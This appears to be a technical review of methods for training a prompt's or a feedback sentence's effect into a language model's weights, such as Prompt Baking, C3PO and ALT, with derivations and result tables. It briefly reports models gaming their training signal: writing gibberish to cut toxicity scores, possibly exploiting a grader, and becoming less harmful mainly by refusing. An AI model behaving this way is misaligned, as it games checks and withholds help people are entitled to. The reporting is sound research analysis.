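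Bhargava and colleagues also baked in prompts containing worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. This improved scores on six tests of mathematics, programming, science and common sense when the test prompt contained no examples. But these prompts were designed to help with such tests, so the gains provide little evidence about how much a sad prompt would lower scores. They argue that baking should do little damage because the targets come from the same model, which probably keeps the weights close to where they began. Even if this is right, baking would copy any harm done by the prompt itself, such as the extra errors Ibrahim and colleagues found with a warm system prompt.

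Baking did better than prompting in long conversations, where models tend to drift away from a persona given in the prompt. On a test of this drift, the prompted model's persona weakened over the conversation, while the baked model's stayed nearly constant and was stronger overall. A user who wants a character to stay sad for forty turns might prefer the baked version, even if its first answer is no sadder.

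### Whose answers to train on

Prompt Baking trains on text that the prompted model wrote, but the trained model has to continue from its own words. If it opens neutrally, its partial answer may be unlike anything in the training data. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that, in the worst case, the total error from small imitation mistakes grows with the square of the answer's length. On-policy training avoids this mismatch by having the model being trained write the answers while the prompted model supplies probabilities for each next token.

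*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to system prompts. It also reverses the KL divergence, putting the student's distribution first. This matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. If the prompted model is sometimes wistful and sometimes despairing, the forward KL used in Prompt Baking penalizes a student that leaves out either mood. Reverse KL mainly penalizes the student for writing text that the teacher would be unlikely to write, so the student can settle on one mood.

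The following table compares both kinds of distillation with prompting on answering multiple-choice medical questions and detecting harmful text. Other researchers had optimized the prompts for these tasks. Figures are percentages correct, and "off-policy" means training on the teacher's answers with forward KL.

| Task | Model | No prompt | Prompted | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
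| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

In every row, both trained models beat the prompted model that served as their teacher. Ye and colleagues saw the same in experiments on mathematics and games, and suggest that the students benefited from practising on more examples of the task. The teacher's accuracy is therefore not an upper limit for its students. It is less clear how practice would affect tone, where the aim is to match the teacher's sadness and there is no correct answer.

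On-policy training also had fewer side effects. When Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model into a 3-billion-parameter one, the student trained on-policy roughly kept its original score on medical questions and scored about 4 points higher than the one trained off-policy.

*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) reports that, on a task built from Wikipedia, training on the teacher's answers improved the student faster than on-policy training, which uses the student's own text, but levelled off at a lower score. On-policy training may be slower because a teacher that continues the student's text predicts much as the student would. For example, after three neutral sentences, even a teacher told to always be sad may continue neutrally, leaving the student almost nothing to learn.

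### Prompt pursuit

A baked model still responds to prompts, including the one already trained into it. When Bhargava and colleagues put that prompt back, scores on instruction following, mathematics and programming rose further. This suggests using the re-prompted model as the next target and repeating the process. Snell and colleagues had described a similar recursive scheme, in which each student becomes the next teacher. Bhargava and colleagues shrink each round to a single gradient step and call the result prompt pursuit:

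$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid z, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\bar\theta$ equals the current weights $\theta$, but the gradient calculation treats it as fixed. After each update, the trainer copies the new weights into $\bar\theta$, so the target changes with the model. On instruction-following tasks, accuracy rose 15–40% above the original prompted model's. The persona also became stronger on the drift test.

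Bhargava and colleagues interpret this as extrapolation, in which the prompt picks out a meaningful direction in weight space and the model can extend the behaviour by moving further along it. But the same loss can simply exaggerate what the model already does. In the invented example, the prompt raises the probability of "dreary" from 0.2 to 0.9, which multiplies the odds by 36. If the prompt has the same effect after baking, the new target is odds of 324 to 1, or a probability of 0.997. Another round gives odds of more than 11,000 to 1, so the model writes "dreary" nearly every time but hasn't learned any new way to be sad.

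Real prompts may not have a constant effect, and pursuit stops when the prompt no longer makes a difference. This could happen with "always be sad" once the model is as sad without the prompt as with it. "Be sadder" has no such endpoint, because a model that follows it should always become sadder than it currently is. The loss would also reach zero if the model learned to ignore the prompt, so a low loss doesn't show that the model has become sadder. Bhargava and colleagues propose deliberately training models to ignore harmful prompts in this way.

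The gains on instructions don't show whether pursuit extrapolates or exaggerates. A stronger tendency to reverse a sentence can only help, because the reversal is either correct or not, but an answer can be too sad. Human readers could compare pursued answers with answers to a stronger prompt, such as "be desperately sad", and judge whether the sadness suits the question or the answers merely repeat the same words.

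Ye and colleagues also found that moving targets can be unstable. They compared a frozen teacher with one that shared the student's changing weights. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the model scored 9.4% without help and 48.4% with guidance in its prompt. Training with the frozen teacher raised the score to 53.9%, but training with the moving teacher raised it to only 18.8%. On medical questions, the scores were 56.8% with the frozen teacher and 50.0% with the moving one. Training with the moving teacher sometimes diverged, though Ye and colleagues note that a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's can reduce the instability. Their experiment only approximates prompt pursuit, since it used reverse KL and the student's own answers, but it makes the large gains in Prompt Baking harder to generalize.

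Re-prompting doesn't always help either. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts on-policy in 14 combinations of task and model, then put the prompts back. In eight of them, accuracy fell, and the prompt often overturned answers that the model had got right without it. In the other six, the prompt either still helped, probably because training was incomplete, or made little difference. The usual loss covers only the model's behaviour without the prompt, so it doesn't prevent behaviour with the prompt from getting worse. In prompt pursuit, the re-prompted model is the teacher, so any such damage would enter the next target.

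Their remedy is an extra penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model's answers without the prompt and its answers with it. With this penalty, the share of correct answers that the prompt overturned fell by 7.2 percentage points on average. A small divergence guarantees that the prompt has little effect on tone. If the divergence is 0.02 nats, adding the prompt can change the probability of a sad answer by at most $\sqrt{0.02/2} = 0.1$. The penalty suits "always be sad", which should be redundant once learned, but it would also remove the difference that drives prompt pursuit.

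### Contradictory prompts in sequence

A user who trained a model to be always sad might later want it to be always happy. Bhargava and colleagues trained two contradictory statements into a model's weights, that Joe Biden was staying in the presidential race and that he was dropping out. The order affected the result more than it did for unrelated prompts. They describe the finding as preliminary, but it suggests that training on "always be sad" and then "always be happy" would give a different model from the reverse order. Neither order is likely to restore the original weights.

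Whether a new command replaces an old one may depend on the texts used in training. Snell and colleagues taught a model to associate numbered labels with four classification tasks, then shuffled the labels and trained it again. When they trained each new label only on text from its own task, accuracy was 68% with the correct label and 61% with the wrong one, because the model had mostly learned to recognize the text and ignore the label. When they trained every label on a mixture of texts, accuracy was 70% with the correct label and 16% with the wrong one.

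The same could happen with moods. If a trainer taught sadness on diary entries and then happiness on holiday plans, the model might write gloomy diary entries and cheerful holiday plans. Using the same range of questions for both commands should make the new mood more likely to replace the old one.

### From one mood to a whole persona

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 personas into three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The personas included humorous, loving and remorseful ones, though none was simply happy or sad. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered questions with a description of the persona in its system prompt, written as about ten first-person statements. The student answered the same questions without the description. The researchers trained the student with DPO to prefer the teacher's answers to its own, then fine-tuned it on 12,000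 texts in which it described itself or talked to another copy of itself. Because the teacher was a different model, the student probably also learned some of GLM's general style.

The trained personas were more persistent than prompted ones. When a user told the models to stop role-playing, prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while trained models usually stayed in character. The self-description stage also made the personas more persistent. In another test, the original model wrote the first answer and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more". A classifier that guessed the persona from the continuation scored between 0.66 and 0.84 (out of 1) after DPO alone and between 0.86 and 0.95 after DPO and self-description training.

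A judge model also rated the trained Llama and Qwen models more coherent than prompted ones in about nine out of ten comparisons, but the figure for Gemma was only 56.5%. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the teacher, so it may have rated answers higher when they resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

The loving persona's description covered only desired behaviour, but training also made the models less inclined to be arrogant. The three models' preferences across about 150 traits became more alike, with the average correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87. A model trained to be happy would probably also become less willing to sound sad, even when sadness is appropriate.

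Maiya and colleagues conclude that training had little effect on general ability, except when the persona was deliberately malicious. This is mostly true of their averages, but the loving version of Qwen fell from 54.7% to 47.4% (standard error 1.2 points) on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Llama barely changed on this test and Gemma improved, so the drop may not generalize. But it resembles the errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found after warmth training, which is a reason to check for it separately.

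*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) warns that context distillation brings "permanent behavioral drift" and proposes a gate that activates the distilled persona only under certain conditions. For "always be sad", such a gate could let the original model write the sorting function. Someone would still have to decide which requests should go to the sad model, and the word "always" provides no basis for choosing them.

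## Turning one sentence into preference pairs

Feedback such as "always be sad" or "be happier" has no stated exceptions, but most feedback is meant for only some prompts. A user who wants shorter emails to a boss may still want long ones to a sister. Stephan and colleagues designed Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO) for this kind of feedback. Given one sentence of feedback, C3PO uses a strong model to work out where it applies. It then trains the target model on preference pairs for those prompts and on the target model's original answers to other prompts.

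### Three sets of prompts

One example of feedback is to answer specific Python questions with a code snippet and no explanation. GPT-4 first lists categories slightly broader than this topic, such as data structures in various languages. Within each category, it writes in-scope prompts, such as "Write a basic Queue class in Python." It also writes near-scope prompts, which are close to the topic but should not trigger the feedback, such as one asking whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. The out-of-scope prompts, such as one about the date of the Haitian revolution, come from an existing collection of mixed requests.

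The instructions to GPT-4 define scope using an imaginary human editor who has to change every answer within the topic. A prompt is in scope if the editor would always have to change the answer, and near scope if the editor would never have to. GPT-4 also checks its near-scope list and rewrites any prompt that falls within the topic.

The model being trained then answers every prompt. For in-scope prompts, it also reads the prompt, its first answer and the feedback, writes two or three sentences about what to change, and produces a revision that should keep everything important. The revision becomes the better answer $y^+$ and the first answer becomes the worse one $y^-$. Nobody compares the two, so a clumsy revision still counts as the better answer.

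The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{in scope}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\text{out of scope}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\text{near scope})$$

The first part is preference training on the pairs. The other two are ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own original answers, which keeps its behaviour from changing on prompts the feedback doesn't cover. Both weights had to be above zero. Stephan and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.2 and found that raising $\lambda_2$ above 0.1 sharply reduced adherence to the feedback while barely improving anything else. They also tried a stricter version that matched the original model's whole probability distribution on out-of-scope prompts, but this made the model much worse at following the feedback where it applied.

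### What the pairs teach

Let $\pi_0$ be the original model and $\pi_+$ the distribution of revised answers. Suppose someone sees two answers to the same prompt, $y$ and $y'$, and has to guess which one is the revision. If the two are independent draws, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is $y$:

$$\frac{\pi_+(y \mid x)\,\pi_0(y' \mid x)}{\pi_+(y \mid x)\,\pi_0(y' \mid x) + \pi_+(y' \mid x)\,\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

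Dividing the top and bottom by the first product turns this into $\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$, where

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_+(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice in which the difference between two options' scores determines how often one is chosen over the other. The pairs therefore imply a reward for each answer, which is the log of the ratio of its probability under the revising policy to its probability under the original one. The reward is high if the command makes the answer much more likely and zero if the command leaves its probability unchanged, however good the answer is.

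The full DPO loss multiplies both log-ratios by a constant $\beta$, which was 1 in the version given earlier. Minimizing this loss amounts to predicting which answer is the revision. The best prediction is the one from Bayes' rule, so at the optimum $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_0)$ equals $r$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_+(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

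Stephan and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with 100 possible answers and 100 million pairs, and the reward they fitted matched the formula.

### How far β carries the command

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a happy one and a neutral one. The original model gives the happy answer with probability 0.4, and revision raises this to 0.8. The odds of a happy answer rise from 2:3 to 4:1, so revision multiplies them by 6. The formula instead multiplies the original odds by $6^{1/\beta}$.

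| β | Original odds multiplied by | Resulting odds | Probability of the happy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | √6, about 2.4 | 1.6 to 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 24 to 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | about 60 million | 40 million to 1 | 0.99999998 |

The choice of $\beta$ determines how much happier "be happier" makes the model. At $\beta = 1$, the trained model matches the reviser. At $\beta = 2$, it moves only part of the way toward the reviser, and at $\beta = 0.5$, it applies the revision's effect twice, much as two rounds of prompt pursuit would.

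A small $\beta$ also amplifies the reviser's habits. Suppose revising makes warmly worded answers twice as likely and answers full of exclamation marks three times as likely. Answers full of exclamation marks then gain on warmly worded ones by a factor of 1.5 at $\beta = 1$, and by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, at $\beta = 0.1$.

Stephan and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, but their models did not get close to 40 million to 1, because a single pass over a small dataset stops well short of the optimum. Values above 0.1 reduced adherence, as the formula predicts. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 should have increased adherence, but it reduced adherence too and increased overgeneralization. In practice, the amount of training matters as well as $\beta$.

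The derivation also treats the two answers in a pair as independent, although the reviser reads the first answer before writing the second. Suppose the reviser keeps every happy draft happy and makes two thirds of the neutral ones happy. The share of happy answers still rises from 0.4 to 0.8, but whenever the two answers differ in mood, the happy one is the revision. The best-fitting difference in reward is therefore infinite, and the optimal policy always gives a happy answer, whatever the value of $\beta$.

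*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows how far such training can overshoot. The experiment used a feature of style that is easy to count, sections with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 of these per answer. After DPO training on pairs in which the preferred answer had three sections and the rejected one had two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Training with the labels swapped lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with three sections in both answers left it at 6.1. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-section answers alone gave 4.4.

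This experiment is close to a test of "be happier" and "be sadder", since it has two opposite directions and a neutral control. It suggests that preference pairs teach a model which direction to move in, but not how far. But swapping the labels on happy pairs would only teach the model to be less happy, which it could achieve by being flat. To get a sadder model, the reviser has to write sad answers.

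### The experiments on 100 sentences

Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on 100 sentences of feedback, half written by themselves and half by GPT-4. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small model from 2023, on one sentence at a time using low-rank adapters. For 14 of the sentences, simple rules could check whether an answer complied, such as by looking for a required word. For the rest, GPT-4 compared the new model's answer with the original model's and scored the difference from −1 to 1.

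Adherence is the average of these scores on in-scope test prompts. Change out of scope is the average of their absolute values on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, so a shift in either direction counts against the method. The overall score is the average of adherence and one minus change out of scope.

| Method | Adherence in scope | Change out of scope | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
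| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Context distillation | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Context distillation plus original answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on the pairs alone | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

The prompted model had instructions to apply the feedback only where relevant, but it still changed its behaviour a great deal elsewhere. Asking it to reason first reduced these changes, but also made it much less adherent to the feedback. DPO on the pairs alone had an overall score below the 0.5 that an unchanged model would get.

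C3PO's advantage comes from combining preference pairs with the original answers. Context distillation with the same original answers changed other behaviour about as little as C3PO did, but its adherence was 0.37, compared with 0.56 for C3PO. Training on the pairs without the original answers changed other behaviour more and didn't produce good adherence either. The reason for this is less clear, but both answers in a pair may have become less likely while the model drifted towards something else. DPO's loss allows this drift, and fine-tuning on ordinary answers limits it.

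According to the paper's abstract, C3PO follows feedback comparably to prompting while reducing overgeneralization by 30%. The averages in the table don't quite match this. Adherence is about a sixth lower than with prompting, and out-of-scope change falls from 0.50 to 0.15, a 70% reduction.

Some of the remaining 0.15 may be noise. GPT-4 graded on a five-point scale, so the smallest difference it could report was 0.5. If it reported a slight difference where there was none in three comparisons out of ten, that alone would give a score of 0.15. The score also doesn't measure changes other than the one the feedback asks for. If training on "be happier" made the model's history answers less accurate but no more cheerful, the score would stay at zero.

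Stephan and colleagues also trained separate adapters for two feedback sentences, added the adapters' weights together, and tested the result on both. Over ten such pairs, adherence barely fell, and out-of-scope behavior changed as much as it did with a single adapter. This is convenient for a user who gives feedback piece by piece, since nothing has to be retrained. But each test sentence applied only in certain contexts, so two of them would rarely affect the same answer. "Be happier" and "be more concise" would both affect nearly every answer, and the effect of adding the adapters for "be happier" and "be sadder" is hard to predict.

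### Should a condolence letter change?

All 100 test sentences were designed to apply only in some contexts. GPT-4 generated half of them, following instructions to combine an effect and a domain in one sentence, such as using a formal tone when emailing a particular colleague. The example in those instructions closest to "be sadder" is to use dramatic, negative endings, but only in creative writing. When GPT-4 later writes the training prompts, its input includes the domain but not the effect.

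"Be happier" specifies an effect but no domain. If the trainer enters "everything" as the topic, the method fails at the first step, because no category is slightly broader than everything and no prompt can be near scope. Someone has to supply a domain the user never mentioned, such as everyday advice and casual conversation.

That choice matters for a prompt such as a request for a condolence letter. If the prompt is in scope, the reviser will try to make the letter happier. A sensible reviser would change very little, but a small $\beta$ can magnify that change. Suppose that 2% of the original letters are inappropriately cheerful and that revising raises this to 3%. The optimal policy's rate is then 3% at $\beta = 1$, but about 57% at $\beta = 0.1$.

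If the trainer treats a condolence letter as near scope, training keeps the model writing it as it did before. Most people who type "be happier" under a dull answer about tomatoes would probably want this, since they were complaining about the model's manner and a condolence letter is in the user's own voice. If the trainer leaves such letters out of all three sets, the outcome depends on how the training generalizes, and DPO on the pairs alone generalized badly.

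In contrast, Maiya and colleagues described their humorous persona as bringing levity even to serious subjects. Their preference training, also with $\beta = 0.1$, had no set of prompts on which the model should drop the persona. They added a penalty on divergence from the original model and a small fine-tuning term on the preferred answers, but neither treats prompts differently when a joke would be inappropriate. A trainer can reasonably want a character that jokes about everything, and here a person wrote that choice down. In C3PO, GPT-4 decides where the feedback applies, and the user never sees the prompts it chose.

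It would be easy to show the user a dozen borderline prompts before training and ask which ones should change, but the user may want some to change only partly. A letter to a friend who has failed an exam could use some cheer, though less than a party invitation. C3PO treats each prompt as either in scope or out of scope. The reviser can vary the amount of cheer from one prompt to the next, but the same $\beta$ then amplifies all of its adjustments.

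The choice of scope also affects the comparison with a model trained to be sadder. The natural exceptions to "be sadder", such as birthday greetings, differ from the exceptions to "be happier", such as condolences. If each model had its own list of exceptions, some of the difference between the models would come from the lists. Using the same in-scope and near-scope prompts for both would avoid this, and training would aim to leave condolences and birthday greetings unchanged in both models.

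### Overgeneralization in newer models

The problem persists in current models, which are far ahead of Mistral-7B. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each of its 1,227 test pairs places the same stored preference and request in two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has enough credit for it in the first situation but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. In the second situation, Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and find another shop.

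When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs and handled both situations properly in only 3.6% to 18.3%. A stored preference differs somewhat from a command, and another model did the scoring, but the result makes it likely that a model with "be happier" in its prompt would apply it to the condolence letter too.

Models may be able to tell which preferences apply even when their answers don't reflect it. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, asked models only to label which preferences applied. On a test involving formal messages, Gemma-4-31B-it correctly ruled out 99% of the preferences that didn't apply. But when it wrote the messages, a judge rated how strongly those same preferences showed up at 9.44 out of 10. Across the models they tested, just saying in the prompt that an answer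 would have to follow shifted the decisions towards applying the preference. The models could still distinguish preferences that applied from those that didn't about as well as before, and subtracting a constant from their decision scores reduced the problem.

This supports C3PO's choice to settle the scope in a separate step before generating answers. It may also help explain why reasoning about relevance inside the prompt worked poorly for Stephan and colleagues, since the same model had to handle both relevance and the answer in one go.

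Training can also spread a style beyond the setting the trainer intended for it. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traced a surge in goblin metaphors in its models to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which metaphors about creatures had received unusually high rewards. The rewards applied only under that personality, but the metaphors increased by nearly the same proportion with and without it.

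Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this on a small scale in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to mention goblins when its system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". The model then mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. They next added a term much like C3PO's, which trained the model on its own original answers to requests with no system prompt. Mentions under the other prompts fell to 4.0%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly to 62.7%. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model worked about as well (4.5% and 61.0%). Stephan and colleagues had found that matching the full distribution hurt adherence, but that may not be true in general.

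The boundary in these experiments was a system prompt, which is much easier for a model to recognize than the difference between a condolence letter and a congratulation letter. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to contexts that are only implied. They also found that a behaviour tends to spread further when the training context resembles the model's default persona. For Qwen3-4B, the average correlation between a context's distance from the default and how confined the behaviour stayed was 0.72. Training on "be happier" with no system prompt would change the default persona itself, so the behaviour should spread about as widely as possible.

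A trainer could also use preference pairs both for prompts where the feedback applies and for prompts where it doesn't. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) uses pairs to train models to resist irrelevant information about a user's persona, and the preferred answers point out when that information has no bearing on the question. Similarly, a trainer could pair a plain condolence letter with a cheerful one and mark the plain letter as better, whereas C3PO shows the model only the original letter. But training on such pairs could also overshoot, and a model that learns to avoid cheerful condolences too thoroughly might write colder letters than it did before training.

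## Learning which answers receive which feedback

C3PO converts a sentence of feedback into pairs of answers, and the trained model then doesn't need the sentence in its prompt. Another family of methods keeps the feedback as text. The model answers a prompt, someone comments on the answer, and the trainer fine-tunes the model to write that answer when the comment comes before the prompt. After many examples, the model has learned which kinds of answers receive which kinds of comments. A user who wants a cheerful reply about tomatoes can then put "that was happy" before the question, and the model writes an answer likely to receive that comment.

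Nobody has to revise an answer or choose between two. A gloomy answer is as useful for training as a cheerful one, since it is a correct example of an answer that receives the comment "that was gloomy". But the user still has to supply the comment at test time. A trainer who wants happier answers to the question alone needs a further step, such as distilling the effect of "that was happy" into the weights.

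### What the training approximates

Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the original model and $p(f \mid x, y)$ the chance that a commenter responds to answer $y$ with feedback $f$. The trainer samples answers, collects comments and maximizes the likelihood of each answer given its comment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{f \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid f, x)$$

Luo and colleagues call the trained model a feedback-conditional policy. They show that the best possible one equals the posterior distribution over answers, given the comment:

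$$P(y \mid x, f) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, p(f \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, p(f \mid x, y')}$$

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are happy and 30% are sad, and a reader says "that was happy" after 90% of the happy answers and 10% of the sad ones. Out of 100 answers, 63 happy and 3 sad ones receive the remark. The model minimizes its loss on these 66 examples by matching their proportions, so after "that was happy" it writes happy answers about 95% of the time.

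The remark is nine times as likely after a happy answer as after a sad one, so conditioning on it multiplies the odds of a happy answer by nine. The size of this change depends on how well the comments distinguish happy answers from sad ones, whereas with preference pairs the trainer sets it through $\beta$. If a careless reader says "that was happy" after 60% of happy answers and 40% of sad ones, conditioning on that comment multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

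Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach the same posterior if the reward were $\log p(f \mid x, y)$. A trainer can't compute that reward for a human reader, because nobody knows the exact probability that a person will make a given remark. The likelihood objective requires only samples of the person's remarks.

Training alone doesn't make this model's answers happier. Averaged over all the comments in the data, 30% of its answers are still sad. The improvement comes from choosing which comment to put in the prompt.

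### ALT

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) introduced ALT, short for "alignment with textual feedback". In the first round, the original model answers without feedback in its prompt. A feedback provider labels each answer, and the trainer fine-tunes the model on the labelled answers. In later rounds, the model answers with the most desirable label in its prompt, and the trainer adds the new answers to the training data with the labels they actually receive.

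An earlier method, Quark, used the same procedure with reward levels instead of words. It sorted answers into levels by score and put a new token with no prior meaning in front of the answers at each level. ALT's labels are ordinary words, so the model starts with some idea of what they mean. Comparing the two methods is therefore a fairly direct test of what the words add.

The first task was to make GPT2-large less toxic. Google's Perspective API automatically scored each text's toxicity, and five labels ranged from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". For each test prompt, Abadal Lloret and colleagues sampled 25 continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score. These highest scores averaged 0.527 for the original model, 0.148 for Quark and 0.082 for ALT. On story prompts from outside the training data, the averages were 0.572, 0.193 and 0.113. ALT's text remained about as fluent as Quark's,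 but only with a penalty on divergence from the original model. Without that penalty, the model could lower its toxicity by writing gibberish.

The paper also reports that ALT's toxicity was 62% lower than that of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but this compares ALT's score of 0.082 with a PPO score of 0.218 from an earlier study. Google updates the toxicity scorer over time, and when the researchers rescored Quark with the current version, its toxicity fell from 0.196 to 0.148. So some of the 62% is probably due to changes in the scorer. ALT's toxicity was 45% lower than Quark's rescored result, which is a fairer comparison.

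Each summary of a Reddit post was labeled "Excellent", "Good", "Mediocre", "Bad" or "Horrible" based on its score from a reward model. Training started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on human summaries. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those from PPO.

| Model | Reward-model score | Average length | Preferred to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human summaries | 2.89 | 31 | not reported |
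| PPO | 3.38 | 68 | |
| Quark | 3.52 | 49 | 36% |
| ALT, five labels | 3.58 | 46 | 50% |
| ALT, free comments | 2.82 | 33 | 33% |

With five labels, ALT matched PPO using 19,000 training prompts instead of 116,000, and its summaries were a third shorter. But it sampled 96 summaries for each prompt and trained on ten, so using fewer prompts may not have reduced computation.

The third task was dialogue. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled each answer from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with one of four labels, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". Training on these labels increased answers with the best label by 49% and reduced harmful ones by 50%. The researchers also trained a model on the same judgements written as numbers, such as "harmful:0,helpful:2". That model became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing to answer, so feedback in words again worked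 better than the same feedback in numbers.

A model learns what a label means from the answers that received it during training, as one sample answer from the ALT model shows. A user asks what to put in a sister's shampoo bottle as a prank. The model replies that it is sorry to hear about the difficult situation and asks the user to say more. The instructions to GPT-3.5-Turbo had included a similar request for details, addressed to a user who suspected a partner of cheating, as an example of a "Harmless and very helpful" answer. The ALT model may have learned that sympathetic questions receive this label even when they don't suit the request. Similarly, a model trained on "that was happy" learns the commenter's idea of happiness.

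### Why free comments failed

Abadal Lloret and colleagues also replaced the five labels for summaries with comments that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote in its own words. After six rounds, the summaries had changed noticeably but were no better. GPT-4 preferred them to the starting model's summaries 51% of the time, which is not a significant difference, and the reward-model score fell slightly.

The researchers suspect that the comments were unreliable, since GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes gave contradictory ones for the same summary. It was more consistent when choosing from a fixed list. They add that longer feedback may be hard for small models with limited context to process.

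Length is the less convincing reason, because the instructions limited each comment to ten words. Overlap between the comments may matter more. A summary with the top score received "Accurate, concise, and clear summary with good coverage", while one scored a point lower received a complaint about missing details followed by "Coherent and accurate". Much of the praise is the same for both, so it hardly separates good summaries from mediocre ones, and the posterior stays close to the original model. The phrase that does separate them varies from comment to comment. More consistent wording could avoid this problem, and Luo and colleagues' experiments a year later suggest that free-form comments can work.

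### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and general reasoning, and used GPT-5-nano to comment on its answers. In the offline stage, the model answered each problem eight times. The researchers dropped problems whose answers were all right or all wrong, and kept one right and one wrong answer to each of the others. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers, putting each answer's comment between two special markers before the problem.

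The online stage starts with a favourable comment $f^+$ from a pool collected earlier. The model answers with $f^+$ in its prompt, GPT-5-nano writes a new comment $f$ on the answer, and the trainer fine-tunes the model to give that answer after $f$. So if the model writes a bad answer despite having $f^+$ in its prompt, the trainer pairs that answer with the criticism it received.

The benefit of this stage is easiest to see when good answers are rare. Suppose a model gives a happy answer only one time in 20, so the odds are 1 to 19, and the reader is the same as before. After offline training, putting "that was happy" in the prompt raises the odds to 9 to 19, so only 32% of answers are happy. An online round starts from those answers and multiplies the odds by nine again, which makes 81% of answers happy. A second round raises this to 97%. These figures hold only if the model fits each round's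 data perfectly and the reader's standards stay the same.

The following table gives average accuracy in percent. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains only on the correct answers.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
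| Feedback-conditional policy, offline and online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

With offline training only, the policy did slightly worse than one trained on correct answers alone. With the online stage added, it matched the best method that used scores. Its 0.3-point leads are too small to show that it is better, since changing the number of updates per batch shifted its mathematics score by 3.4 points.

The comparison also relied partly on scores, despite the paper's title. GPT-5-nano had the reference answer when it judged correctness, and its numerical scores determined which comments entered the favourable pool. But the loss itself contains no reward, which may have helped. GPT-5-nano ended up scoring GRPO's answers higher than the policy's, although GRPO's were no more accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy avoided exploiting the scorer.

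Casual comments also worked, though less well. In a smaller setup, comments in the style of an ordinary user gave 32.8% on mathematics, compared with 35.3% for those in the style of a professional reviewer. Training the model to predict the comment from the answer, the reverse of the policy's task, gave only 9.1%.

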